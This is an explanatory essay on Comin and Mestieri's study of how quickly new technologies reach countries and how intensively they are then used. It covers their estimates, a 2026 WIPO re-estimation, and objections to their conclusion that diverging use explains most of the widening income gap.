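# Comin and Mestieri on when new technologies arrive in a country and how intensively they are used

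## The question, and the difference between arrival and use

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology from its inventors to users elsewhere. It matters for economic growth because most firms and governments do little research and become more productive mainly by adopting existing methods. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) separate how late a technology reaches a country from how much the country uses it afterwards. Their article covers 25 technologies, from spinning machinery to the internet, and 139 countries over two centuries. The figures quoted from it come from the July 2017 manuscript on the website of CREI, an economics research centre in Barcelona.

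Average income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times the average in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. ("Western" refers to seventeen rich countries, including Japan, listed by the economic historian Angus Maddison.) Over the same two centuries the major technologies reached nearly every country, and newer ones arrived sooner after their invention. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) observed in a working paper with the same title that railways and telegrams often took many decades to reach a country, while computers, mobile phones and the internet took a few decades on average, and in some cases less than one. If better technology makes countries richer, its spread should have narrowed the income gap.

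Comin and Mestieri conclude that the delay before new technologies arrive shrank faster in poor countries than in rich ones, while poor countries' use of those technologies fell further behind. They calculate that the two trends together account for about three quarters of the widening of the income gap.

Looking only at whether a technology has arrived in a country can mislead, because it leaves out how much the country uses it. The economist David Weil argued that poor countries lag much less in technology than in income. He reasoned that if technology explained the income gap and improved by 2 percent a year, India would be using the methods the United States used a century earlier, yet Indian producers have computers and mobile phones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, replied that the number of computers and phones India uses matters too.

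### Diffusion curves

A diffusion curve traces the spread of a technology over time. The best-known version is S-shaped and goes back to Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a study of why some parts of the United States took up hybrid seed corn so much earlier and more fully than others. He fitted a logistic curve to each state and crop district, which reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it went and where it levelled off. Later researchers applied the same curve to the share of potential adopters (firms, doctors, households) who had taken up a technology:

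share at time t = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))

Here δ₁ is the ceiling, δ₃ sets the speed of growth, and δ₂ shifts the curve earlier or later. The share grows fastest when it reaches half its ceiling. A common explanation for the slow start is that people learn about a technology from those who already have it, and few people have it at first.

In their handbook chapter *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) describe two drawbacks of measuring diffusion by the share of adopters. The measure requires surveys of individual firms or households, which exist for few countries and few technologies. It also counts a company as an adopter whether one of its workers uses the technology or all of them do, so it can hide important differences in how intensively companies use it. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that differences in how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and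 looms around 1910 accounted for most of the productivity differences between countries.

Comin and the economist Bart Hobijn therefore collected data on how much each technology was used. Their Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset, or CHAT, covers 104 technologies in 161 countries from about 1800 to 2003. In *The CHAT Dataset*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) explain that a series may measure equipment (tons of sailing ships), output (tons of steel from a given type of furnace) or users (households with cable television). Such national totals are much easier to find than surveys.

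The 2014 chapter reports a test of whether the amount of a technology in use follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve over time. The curve failed to describe 53 percent of the 3,921 pairs of a technology and a country. A share cannot pass 100 percent, but the number of cars or the tonnage of rail freight has no such limit, and in more than a thousand of the pairs the curve's supposed ceiling kept rising.

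What the amounts show instead is a family resemblance. If one plots the logarithm of telephone lines relative to GDP, country by country, the curves rise steeply at first and then flatten towards a steady slope, and they look like copies of a single curve that someone has slid to the right and down by different distances. Comin and Mestieri's chapter writes the idea, before any adjustment for income, roughly as follows:

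log amount = V + bt + k ln(t − τ − H)

The technology was invented at date τ, so its age is t − τ. The constants b and k depend only on the technology, while V and H differ between countries. A larger H moves the curve to the right, because the technology arrives H years after its invention. A lower V moves the curve down. If two countries differ only in V, the one with the lower V has the same fraction of the other's amount at every stage, because the scale is logarithmic.

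Personal computers reached Vietnam much sooner after the United States than steam and motor ships reached Indonesia after Britain, but they were used less intensively relative to the leading country. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer put the sideways gap, which measures the delay in arrival, at 11 years for computers and 131 years for ships. The vertical gap, which measures the difference in intensity of use, was 1.6 on the log scale for computers and 0.9 for ships.

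### What the two shifts measure

The sideways shift is the adoption lag. In the model, a technology is a long series of versions, or vintages, each a little more productive than the one before, and a country uses every vintage up to some point short of the frontier. The adoption lag, D, is the age of the best vintage in use. It is both how long the country waits before first using the technology and how many years it stays behind the frontier afterward. For example, the article dates the telephone to 1876, so a country with a lag of 50 years gets its first telephones in 1926, and in 1960 its most advanced equipment is of a 1910 design.

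The vertical shift is the intensity of use, I, once the effects of income and of the lag itself are out of the way. Comin and Mestieri define it as

I = (1 + ζ)^(−α) × N^(ψ−1)

N is the number of producers in the country who use the technology to make a good or service. The exponent ψ determines how much additional users raise productivity. At ψ = 1 they have no effect, and above 1 they raise I. The tax rate ζ applies to the goods that embody the technology, such as looms or lorries, and can differ between technologies. The weight of those goods in production is α, which the article sets at 0.3. The "tax" also represents other obstacles to using the technology. For example, interest groups may use the political system to restrict it, cars are of little use without roads, and firms cannot buy machines if they cannot borrow.

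A tax of 50 percent lowers I by about 11 percent, since 1.5 to the power −0.3 is 0.89. It lowers the amount produced with the technology much more, because buyers respond to the higher price by switching to the products of other technologies. With the article's average estimate of how readily buyers switch, each 1 percent change in I changes that output by about 4.6 percent, so the same tax cuts it by about 43 percent if national income and wages do not change. Intensity is thus measured on a scale of productivity, and a country with half the Western intensity would produce far less than half as much with the technology as Western countries do, given the same income and lag.

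Comin and Mestieri estimate how intensively a country uses a technology relative to the Western average, which lets them compare technologies measured in different units, such as tons of steel and numbers of computers. They do not separate the number of users from how much each one uses the technology, so a low intensity can mean few users, light use by each, or both. They also take no position on which barriers matter most.

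### Shares, use per user and usage lags

The amount of a technology used per person depends on the share of people who use it and how much each user uses it. Comin and Mestieri's chapter gives the example of bank cards, where card payments per person equal the fraction of people who hold a card times the average number of payments per cardholder. Suppose that in one country 20 percent of people hold a card and each pays with it 50 times a year, while in another 50 percent hold one and each pays with it 20 times. Both countries make ten payments per person a year, so if their incomes and adoption lags are also equal, they have the same measured intensity of use even though different shares of people hold cards.

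Comin and colleagues define the usage lag, which is distinct from the similarly named adoption lag, as the number of years since the United States last had the level of use that a given country has now. Uruguay's electricity output per person in 1990 matched the American level of 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo report in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, that Vietnam's level of computer use in 1994 matched the American level of 1980, a usage lag of 14 years.

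Neither number shows when a technology arrived. A country that received computers in the same year as the United States and always had half as many per person would have no extra adoption lag, but would still show a usage lag. The measure needs no model, only a long American series for comparison, but it combines late arrival, light use and low income in one figure.

### Two meanings of "extensive margin"

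Economists often call whether someone uses a technology the extensive margin and how much they use it the intensive margin. They differ on whether that "someone" is a country or a person or firm. Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, apply the terms to countries. The extensive margin is the time a country takes to adopt a technology, and the intensive margin is how many units it demands, relative to total demand, once the technology is there. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer use the terms the same way. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito apply them to people or firms, as do Fink and colleagues when they describe the S-curve, so the extensive margin is the share of potential adopters who have adopted. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, use both senses within a few pages.

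When a farmer buys a first tractor thirty years after tractors reached the country, Griliches's successors record a gain on the extensive margin. Comin and Mestieri count the purchase as an increase in intensity of use, because the technology had already arrived, so a rising share of users raises intensity. This affects how one reads the main result, since poor countries could fall behind in intensity by having fewer owners, even if those owners used the technology as heavily as owners in rich countries do.

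Earlier versions of the work add to the confusion. In a 2010 *American Economic Review* paper, Comin and Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies but not intensity. Comin and Mestieri added the vertical shift in a 2010 working paper, also for 15 technologies. Their 2013 working paper covered 25 and called the vertical shift the "penetration rate", which many readers would take to mean the share of users. In their 2018 article, they settled on "intensity of use".

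### Three awkward cases

Suppose an up-to-date mobile network covers a whole population but few people subscribe. The adoption lag is short, but intensity is low if the data count subscribers. For 2G, 3G and 4G networks, Fink and colleagues instead used the number of people within reach of a signal. By that count, they put developing countries at 135 percent of the advanced-economy intensity for 4G. For mobile phones, which CHAT counts by users, their average estimate works out at about 43 percent. The 4G figure reflects where companies built masts, regardless of how many people subscribe.

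The opposite difficulty arises when everyone uses a technology, but rarely. If every household has electricity and switches it on for an hour a week, the share of users is 100 percent but use per user is tiny. CHAT measures electricity in kilowatt-hours, so intensity is correctly low. But Comin and Hobijn define the internet series as the number of people with access, so a country where everyone went online once a month would look the same as one where everyone was online all day. For the internet, the article's "intensity of use" is therefore closer to a share of users adjusted for income and lag.

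The lag is hard to define when a country adopts a technology early but keeps using an old version. If a country installs telephones two years after their invention and keeps the same equipment for forty years, its lag by date of arrival is two years. Measured by the age of the best vintage in use, the lag starts at two years and grows by a year every year. A country that adopts late but starts with the newest equipment has a long lag by the first measure and none by the second. The model rules out both cases because it assumes that each country has a single, constant lag for each technology and adopts vintages in order. Checking that assumption directly would require records of which vintages each country used, and Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that such data are lacking. CHAT counts tractors without regard to their design, so the age of the best one in use has to be inferred from the shape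 of the curve.

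## How the two measures are estimated, and what the estimates show

To put numbers on the sideways and vertical shifts, Comin and Mestieri fit a single equation to every technology in every country. For a series that counts output, such as tons of steel, the equation is

y_τ = β₀ + β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(µ − 1) ln(t − τ − D) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

The left side is the logarithm of the amount produced with the technology in year t. On the right, y is the logarithm of national income, and y − l is the logarithm of income per worker, which stands in for wages. Higher wages raise the cost of producing with the technology and so reduce demand for it. β₀ covers economy-wide conditions that affect all technologies at a given time, β₁ is a constant for one technology in one country, β₂t is a trend common to all countries, and ε is the error. The adoption lag D appears inside the logarithm as part of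 t − τ − D, the number of years since the country started using the technology.

The earlier figure of 4.6 percent more output for each 1 percent of intensity comes from the coefficient β₃, which equals θ/(θ − 1). The parameter θ depends on how readily buyers switch between technologies, and its average estimate is 1.28. For series that count machines, the formula is 1/(θ − 1), or about 3.6. The parameter µ governs the gain from using a wider range of vintages. Comin and Mestieri set µ at 1.3, based on earlier studies of price markups, and 1 − α at 0.7, labour's share of income in the United States.

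### Telling a late start from light use

Because of the logarithm, use grows quickly at first and more slowly later. With the values above, the logarithm adds about 14 percent a year to use in the tenth year after adoption and less than 5 percent in the thirtieth. If two countries have the same income, the one whose curve is flattening faster must have started more recently. Comin and Mestieri can therefore estimate the lag from the curvature, even where the records begin some years after the technology arrived. Eventually the logarithm hardly matters and the curves run parallel. The remaining difference in height is the difference in β₁, from which they calculate intensity of use after adding back a small loss of productivity from always using older vintages.

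An example that is not in the article, but uses the same parameter values, shows why the adoption lag and intensity have to be separated. Suppose two countries have equal incomes and equal intensity, but the first has an adoption lag of one year and the second a lag of two. Three years after the invention, the first country has used the technology for two years and the second for one. The lag term alone makes use in the first country 2 to the power 1.37, or about 2.6, times the level in the second. Thirty years after the invention, they have used it for 29 and 28 years, and the difference is about 5 percent.

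Now suppose both countries have a lag of one year, but the second has 81 percent of the first one's intensity. The gap in use is again about 2.6-fold in year three, and it is the same in year thirty. We could not tell the two cases apart with data only for year three, so an early gap in use is not yet evidence of a gap in intensity.

Estimating the lag requires records that cover at least part of the curve's bend. If the records begin after the curve has straightened, a simple trend fits them just as well, and the lag could be almost anything. The method also assumes that nothing else bends the curve. If a government put a tariff on lorries twenty years after they arrived, the resulting slowdown could distort the estimated lag. Comin and Mestieri concede that they cannot rule out this kind of bias.

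Comin and Mestieri estimate the equation in two stages. They first estimate β₂ and β₃ for each technology using data from the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which have the longest and probably the most accurate records. (They use Germany instead of the United Kingdom for railways and instead of the United States for tractors, because the early records are missing.) They then hold β₂ and β₃ fixed and estimate the remaining parameters, about 2,500, for all countries at once.

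Ideally each country would have its own β₀ for every decade, but only nine countries have data on all 25 technologies. Comin and Mestieri therefore use one set of decade effects for Western countries and another for the rest. As a result, a lasting handicap that sets one country apart from its group, such as a long civil war, can show up as low intensity in all its technologies. When Comin and Mestieri split the non-Western countries into four income groups, the estimates hardly changed.

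### The estimated lags and intensities

The data contain 1,841 technology-country pairs. Comin and Mestieri keep an estimate only if the implied adoption date falls after the invention, give or take 5 to 20 years, and the lag differs from zero at the 5 percent significance level. That leaves 1,189 pairs, or 65 percent. Most of the implausible estimates come from series that don't include the bend in the curve. They keep about three-quarters of the Western pairs and about three-fifths of the others, so the estimates describe poor countries less completely. Very short lags are also harder to distinguish from zero, so the significance test may remove some of the quickest adopters.

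The average adoption lag is 42 years. The table gives averages for selected technologies, with Comin and Mestieri's logarithms of intensity converted to percentages.

| Technology | Invention date | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (% of Western level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71 |
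| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30 |
| Harvesters | 1912 | 36 | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |
| All 25 technologies | | 42 | 47 |

The averages in the last column include the Western countries. Comin and Mestieri describe the 47 percent in their introduction as the average for non-Western countries, but 306 of the 1,189 pairs behind it are Western, and those average 100 percent by construction. Without them, the average is about 36 percent. The gap is far larger in quantities, since 47 percent of the Western intensity corresponds to only about 3 percent of the output at equal income and lag.

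Countries also differ much less in when they received recent technologies. The standard deviation of the lag is 65 years for ships and 2 years for personal computers. The standard deviation of intensity, on the log scale, is almost the same for both technologies, at 0.63 for ships and 0.56 for computers.

### Shorter lags, wider gaps in intensity

To measure the trends, Comin and Mestieri regress the logarithm of each measure on the year of invention, giving each technology equal weight. Adoption lags fall by 0.76 percent with each later year of invention in Western countries and by 1.06 percent elsewhere. (The manuscript's text has 1.106, a misprint of the coefficient in its table.) On the fitted lines, a technology invented in 1820 has a lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years in the rest of the world. For one invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years, so the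 gap shrinks from more than four decades to three or four years.

The intensity of use in non-Western countries, relative to Western ones, falls by 0.50 percent for each year later that a technology was invented. On the fitted line, it drops from 55 percent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to 24 percent for one invented in 1983.

This divergence could be an artefact of the method, and Comin and Mestieri test several ways this could happen. For example, the method assumes that each technology's curve has the same curvature in every country. When they let the curvature vary by country, they could not reject a common value in 94 percent of cases. That is about what one would expect if the assumption were true, since a 5 percent test wrongly rejects about one time in twenty. But the test is weak for countries with short records. A better reason to think the assumption doesn't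 create the divergence is that the decline in intensity becomes steeper, at 0.65 percent a year, when the curvature can vary.

The basic equation also assumes that demand for a technology rises in proportion to national income. If demand for goods such as cars and telephones grows faster than income, some of the effect of poverty will show up as low intensity. Comin and Mestieri estimated the income elasticity from the histories of the United States, Britain and France and found values between 1.58 and 1.99, well above the assumed 1. With those values the decline is 0.44 percent a year. This check assumes that demand in poor countries responds to income as it did in the three rich ones.

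The correction for lags might also produce divergence by itself. It raises the estimated intensity of late adopters, and non-Western countries had the longest lags for the oldest technologies, so it makes their early performance look better. Without the correction, the decline is still 0.37 percent a year, so about a quarter of the trend depends on it.

### A steady decline or a few unusual technologies

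The evidence that intensity declined steadily is weaker than the evidence that the gap widened. The year of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation in non-Western intensity (R² = 0.11). Comin and Mestieri consider whether the gap jumped around 1860 instead of growing continuously, and report that a straight line fits better. A break in 1913 fits much worse, with an R² of 0.02.

The averages by technology do not fit a straight line well, however. The widest gaps are for harvesters, cars, tractors, lorries and telephones, which all date from 1876 to 1912. For cars, the line predicts a non-Western intensity of about 40 percent, but the average is only 27 percent even with Western countries included. For personal computers, the line predicts about 26 percent, but the actual non-Western average must be at least 44 percent, even if all seventeen Western countries are in the sample.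 Gaps in intensity were narrow for the technologies of the early industrial era, very wide for several from the decades around 1900, and somewhat narrower for computers and mobile phones.

The kind of technology may therefore matter as well as its date. Farmers and households buy tractors, cars and telephones one at a time, whereas a few companies or a government can run a country's railways, telegraphs and steelworks. Electric arc furnaces fit this pattern. They date from 1907, in the middle of the period with the widest gaps, yet their average intensity is 72 percent. Comin and Mestieri looked briefly at other characteristics, such as how much capital a technology requires, and found nothing that explained the trend.

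### The re-estimation at WIPO

Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 31 technologies. They added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), and kept 57 percent of 2,233 pairs. They class seventeen countries as "advanced" economies and the rest as "developing". Their average lag is 41 years. Lags are again shorter for later inventions, falling by 1.22 percent per year of invention date in developing economies and 0.68 percent in advanced ones. They estimate that intensity across all countries, including the advanced economies, averages 53 percent of the advanced level. Their regression gives 44 percent for developing economies alone.

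Their results on the trend in intensity differ from those of 2018. Across all 31 technologies, developing economies show no significant trend. For inventions before 1990, intensity falls by 0.29 percent a year. For later inventions, it rises by 1.22 percent a year in one specification and about 0.45 percent in another. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) presents this as a historical reversal, in which the gap in intensity first widened and is now narrowing.

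Some of the difference for older technologies comes from estimates that changed between the two studies. Estimated average intensity rose from 30 to 57 percent of the rich-country level for tractors and from 38 to 95 percent for fertilizer. Only 20 countries passed the quality test for fertilizer in 2026, compared with 92 in 2018. About half of the new lags for tractors are 69 years and about half of those for fertilizer are 51 years, and both imply adoption in 1961. It is unlikely that so many countries started in the same year, and 1961 may instead be when the records begin. If the lags are too long, the method counts light use as late arrival and underestimates the gap in intensity.

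The reversal after 1990 comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G, because the solar, wind and electric-car technologies were all invented earlier. The three networks supply 98 usable country-technology pairs, 15 of them from advanced economies, so the benchmark for each network is based on about five countries. For 2G, 23 of 110 pairs passed the test. The 2G records start in 2000, nine years after the first 2G network, when much of the bend in the curve may already have passed.

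A trend estimated from three invention dates is fragile. Estimated intensity is 110 percent of the advanced level for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G, so it does not rise steadily. The specification that produces the 0.45 percent figure gives the newer technologies their own slope but not their own starting level. The figure therefore reflects the high average for the three networks, which appears as an upward slope, rather than a trend among them.

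### Why 135 percent does not mean more use

Menéndez, Fink and Raffo (2026), in *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, interpret the figures as showing that developing countries leapfrogged, skipping fixed telephone lines and now using mobile technology more intensively than advanced economies do. But the series for these networks measure coverage rather than use. The data come from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which counts everyone within reach of a signal, "regardless of whether they use the service" (ITU, 2025).

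The 135 percent is not a ratio of coverage either. According to ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025), 5G networks alone reach 84 percent of people in high-income countries, so 4G or better reaches at least that many. A country with 135 percent of that coverage would cover more than its whole population. The excess must come from the adjustments for income and adoption lag. Those adjustments fit coverage poorly because coverage stops growing once a network reaches everyone, while the equation's curve has no ceiling. This flattening can distort both the estimated lag and the estimated intensity.

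Actual use differs greatly between low-income and high-income countries. In low-income countries 4G covers 56 percent of people, but ITU estimates that only 23 percent use the internet, compared with 94 percent in high-income countries. Low-income countries have 70 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, and high-income countries have 142. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most* (2025) puts average mobile data per subscription at 2.2 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 17.9 in high-income ones, about eight times as much.

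These comparisons do not adjust for income or late arrival, so they do not prove that intensity, as Comin and Mestieri define it, is still diverging. Fink and colleagues adjust for both when they study personal computers and the internet, and the gap remains wide, as it does for mobile phones. Average intensity, including the advanced economies, is 50 percent of the advanced level for computers and 44 percent for the internet. Testing whether the divergence has reversed would require estimating the same equation with subscriptions or data traffic for 3G and 4G.

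## From technology use to income: the argument and the objections

The estimates so far describe individual technologies. To get from them to national income, Comin and Mestieri rely on four premises:

1. The 25 technologies are representative of all the technologies invented over the past two centuries.
2. A country's adoption lag and intensity of use determine how productive each technology is there.
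3. The productivity of the individual technologies adds up to the productivity of the whole economy.
4. With the estimated trends in lags and intensity as inputs, the model produces income paths like those in the historical data.

They conclude that differences in how technologies spread account for most of the widening gap between Western and non-Western incomes.

Comin and Mestieri assume that their sample is representative and say they know of no more comprehensive data. They chose technologies with records from both rich and poor countries and from the early years of use, so the choice reflects data quality more than economic importance. Each technology has the same weight in the estimated trends, so liver transplants count as much as electricity.

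### From one technology to a whole economy

In the model, the productivity of a technology in a country is the product of four terms:

A_τ = economy-wide productivity × N^(ψ−1) × e^(στ + γ(t − D)) × gain from the range of vintages

N^(ψ−1) is the part of intensity that depends on the number of producers using the technology. The exponential term is the productivity of the best vintage in use. Vintages of an existing technology improve at the rate γ, and σ is the additional improvement from newer technologies. A longer lag D lowers the exponential term and leaves the country with fewer vintages.

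National productivity combines all the technologies in use:

A = [∫ A_τ^(1/(θ−1)) dτ]^(θ−1)

At the article's average estimate of θ, the exponent inside the integral is about 3.6, so more productive technologies get much more weight because buyers switch to them. National income is proportional to A^(1/0.7), since higher productivity also leads firms to use more equipment.

If each country has the same lag and intensity for all its technologies, the long-run income gap between two countries depends on just two differences:

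log income gap = g × (difference in lags) + (difference in log intensity) / 0.7

Here g is the rate at which improvements in the best available technology raise income. For a technology invented in 1820, the fitted lines give a gap between Western countries and the rest of the world of 42.5 years in adoption lag and 0.6 in log intensity. With g at its pre-industrial value of 0.2 percent a year, calculated Western income is about 2.5 times the rest of the world's. Almost all of that difference is due to intensity, because at such a low g a 42.5-year delay makes the leading country only about 9 percent richer. If g is 2 percent, the same delay makes it 2.3 times as rich.

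Inferring productivity from intensity depends on an assumption about taxes. Measured intensity combines the number of producers with the "tax" on equipment, but only the number of producers appears in A_τ. To add up the technologies, Comin and Mestieri assume that a country taxes them all at the same rate. They note that if the rates differ, taxes also affect national output directly, independently of technology. The simulation treats the whole gap in intensity as a gap in productivity.

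### The simulation

The simulation has one Western and one non-Western economy. Comin and Mestieri set g at 0.2 percent a year, Western Europe's growth rate between 1500 and 1800, until 1765, their date for James Watt's steam engine. It then jumps to 2 percent, half from new technologies and half from better vintages of existing ones. Lags and intensity follow each group's fitted trend until 1983, when the internet was invented, and stay constant afterwards. Everything else is the same in both economies, so only lags and intensity can make their incomes differ.

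Growth in the simulated Western economy stays at its pre-industrial rate until about 1830, because the new technologies take decades to arrive. It reaches 2 percent by 1900. Non-Western growth starts to rise around 1870 and is still only 1.5 percent in 2000. The simulated income gap between the two economies widens 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9-fold in Maddison's data.

| Growth of income per person (% a year) | 1820–1913, simulated | 1820–1913, actual | 1913–2000, simulated | 1913–2000, actual |
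|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 0.80 | 1.21 | 2.13 | 1.95 |
| Rest of the world | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Difference | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The estimation does not force the simulated incomes to match the actual ones, so the resemblance is evidence for the model. But the model matches the difference in income between the two groups better than it matches the income of either group. In the simulation, both groups grow too slowly before 1913 and too fast afterwards, so much of the error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

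Comin and Mestieri say that the model "slightly underpredicts" growth in the nineteenth century, yet simulated Western growth before 1913 is a third below the actual rate. For the United States and Canada, which they simulate separately, simulated growth is 0.73 percent a year, less than half the actual 1.63 percent. Something other than the modelled spread of technology must have driven much of the actual growth, or the technologies arrived sooner than the trend lines imply. Letting the frontier accelerate gradually over a century does not help, because it delays growth everywhere.

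The simulated income ratio in 2000 is also close to the actual one, 7.4 against 7.2, but this is because two errors offset each other. The simulation starts from a ratio of 2.5 in 1820, when the actual ratio was 1.9, and then widens the gap too little.

### What the 75 percent measures

Comin and Mestieri get their figure of 75 percent by dividing 2.95 by 3.9. This is a generous way to calculate the share, because a model in which the gap did not widen at all would have a factor of 1 and still appear to explain 26 percent of the divergence.

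One alternative is to compare the increases. The simulated gap grows by 195 percent and the actual gap by 290 percent, so the simulated increase is 67 percent of the actual one. Another is to compare the logarithms of the increases' growth factors, which gives 80 percent. Logarithms suit the question best, because a model with no widening gets a share of zero and the contributions of successive periods add up. The growth rates also give 80 percent, since the simulated difference between the two groups over the whole period is 0.60 percentage points a year and the actual difference is 0.75.

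Comin and Mestieri also changed their main estimate of how much of the divergence technology accounted for. In a 2012 draft, they wrote "at least two thirds." In the 2013 working paper, they reported 80 percent, because technology accounted for a 3.2-fold widening and the actual widening was fourfold.

How much the income gap widens in the simulation depends moderately on the model's settings. It widens by a factor of 2.50 if all growth comes from better vintages and 3.29 if it all comes from new technologies. If the intensity of use drops once instead of declining steadily, the factor is 2.63. In logarithms, these results are 67 to 88 percent of the actual divergence.

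The income gap depends more on the trend in intensity. The 2018 trend line ends at 24 percent of Western intensity, which corresponds to a 7.5-fold income gap in the long run. With the slower decline that Fink and colleagues estimated for technologies invented before 1990, the gap would be about fivefold.

### Holding lags or intensity fixed

To see what drives the divergence, Comin and Mestieri rerun the simulation with one or both measures fixed at their pre-industrial levels.

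| What changes over time | Widening of the income gap, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Lags and intensity | 2.95-fold |
| Neither | 2.1-fold |
| Intensity only (lags fixed) | 3.5-fold |
| Lags only (intensity fixed) | almost none |

The income gap between Western and non-Western countries doubles even when neither adoption lags nor intensity of use changes. Non-Western countries begin to benefit from the Industrial Revolution about 80 years after Western ones, and once the technological frontier advances faster, the same delay in adopting technology leaves a country further behind in income.

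With intensity held fixed, the simulated income gap is 16 percent wider in 1900 than in 1820, compared with 32 percent in the full simulation. Comin and Mestieri therefore attribute half of the nineteenth-century divergence to lags, though this is half of the simulated divergence, which is smaller than the actual one. During the twentieth century, lags converged as they fell faster in non-Western countries, and with intensity held fixed, the income gap is almost back to its 1820 level by 2000. In the full simulation, the gap keeps growing because intensity diverges.

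The share of the income gap due to intensity of use depends on whether adoption lags converge. Divergence in intensity raises the final gap from 2.1-fold to 3.5-fold if lags stay fixed, but from almost nothing to 2.95-fold if they converge. Intensity matters less when lags are long, because newer technologies then arrive too late for light use of them to affect income much by 2000. The safest reading is that, given how much lags actually converged, incomes would hardly have diverged if intensity had not diverged too.

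### Objections about cause and data

One objection is that intensity is just a name for whatever keeps countries from using technology. If poor countries use fewer tractors because they lack roads, credit or schooling, then blaming their poverty on low intensity doesn't identify the real cause. Comin and Mestieri accept this, and write that they do not intend to explain why use diverged. They briefly checked other characteristics of technologies and found that the date of invention is unrelated to how much capital a technology requires, whether its products can be traded, or whether it is general-purpose, meaning useful across many industries. For example, railways needed heavy investment and spindles needed little, and recent technologies vary similarly.

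Comin and Mestieri's result is still more informative than the usual finding that productivity differs between countries. Economists normally measure total factor productivity (TFP) as the output left over after they account for labour and other inputs. Comin and Mestieri instead start from counts of machines and tons of output, and trace much of the difference to how intensively countries use technologies that have already arrived. But this is an accounting result, so it does not show that a government could close the income gap by supplying more machines.

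Causation could also run the other way, with rich countries using more technology because they are rich. The basic equation already adjusts for income. When Comin and Mestieri use their higher estimates of how strongly demand responds to income, the simulated income gap widens by a factor of 2.62. That is 67 percent of the actual factor by their method, or 71 percent when the factors are compared in logarithms. So extra demand from richer buyers does not explain most of the result.

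However, income can affect use in other ways. A country that grows rich for some unrelated reason can build roads and schools, and these make cars and computers more useful. In the model, the resulting increase in intensity would be counted as a cause of growth. Comin and Mestieri argue that using a model avoids the bias that this feedback would cause in an ordinary regression of income on technology. That is true only if intensity affects income in the way the model assumes, and the simulation does not test this.

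The income data are another weakness. Comin and Mestieri have no 1820 income figure for 106 of the 145 non-Western countries, so they assign them the median of the countries that have one. They do the same for 67 countries in 1913. If the typical non-Western income in 1820 was 20 percent lower than they assume, incomes diverged only 3.1-fold, and the simulation explains 95 percent of that divergence in logarithms. If it was 20 percent higher, incomes diverged 4.7-fold, and the share falls to 70 percent. The claim that technology use matters a great deal holds in both cases, but the data don't justify a figure as exact as 75 percent.

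### Why intensity might have diverged

In his 2016 essay *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, Comin suggests that the missing cause is technological knowledge. People learn to use a new technology by working with earlier ones and by studying them at school, so countries that adopted early find it easier to use later technologies. The Industrial Revolution sped up both the arrival of new technologies and the growth of this advantage.

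Comin's evidence is that countries ahead in a sector around 1500 set up schools to teach its skills and later had an advantage in adopting newer technologies in that sector. This is stronger evidence that leads persist than that they grow, and a widening gap in intensity requires them to grow. The theory also fits telephones poorly, since average intensity relative to the West is higher for mobile phones than for the older landlines.

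Comin prefers knowledge as an explanation for poverty partly because the usual explanations do not fit the timing. Climate was much the same in 1800 as in 2000, so on its own it cannot explain why small income gaps became large. Political institutions have become more similar over the past century, which should have narrowed the gaps. But a fixed difference such as climate can matter more as technology changes. A tropical climate holds a country back only a little while farmers everywhere rely on local seeds, but much more once laboratories in temperate countries develop the best ones.

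Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, find evidence of this kind in agriculture. They combined data on new plant varieties, patents and farm output with the global distribution of crop pests and diseases. Researchers concentrate on conditions in the leading countries, and places with different pests and diseases adopt less of the resulting technology and produce less. Moscona and Sastry estimate that this mismatch explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

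Moscona and Sastry's finding conflicts with Comin and Mestieri's assumption that a given vintage of a technology is equally productive everywhere. A seed that suits Iowa but fails in Uganda would appear in Comin and Mestieri's estimates as low intensity of use in Uganda. The income calculation could still be roughly right, but the remedy would be different. Removing taxes or extending credit would do little for farmers who have good reason not to buy the seed, while research on local pests might help a lot. Moscona and Sastry's estimate covers only agriculture, and it measures the size of the gap rather than its growth since 1820.

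### Income convergence since the 1990s

Since the mid-1990s poorer countries have, on average, grown faster than richer ones. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, regressed growth on initial income for different starting years and found that the relationship changed direction in the 1990s. American income per person was nearly 30 times India's in 1990 and 9 times in 2017. The change came mainly from faster growth in developing countries, which also had fewer severe slumps. In the 1980s, 42 percent of low-income countries had negative average growth, compared with 16 percent in the 2000s and 2010s.

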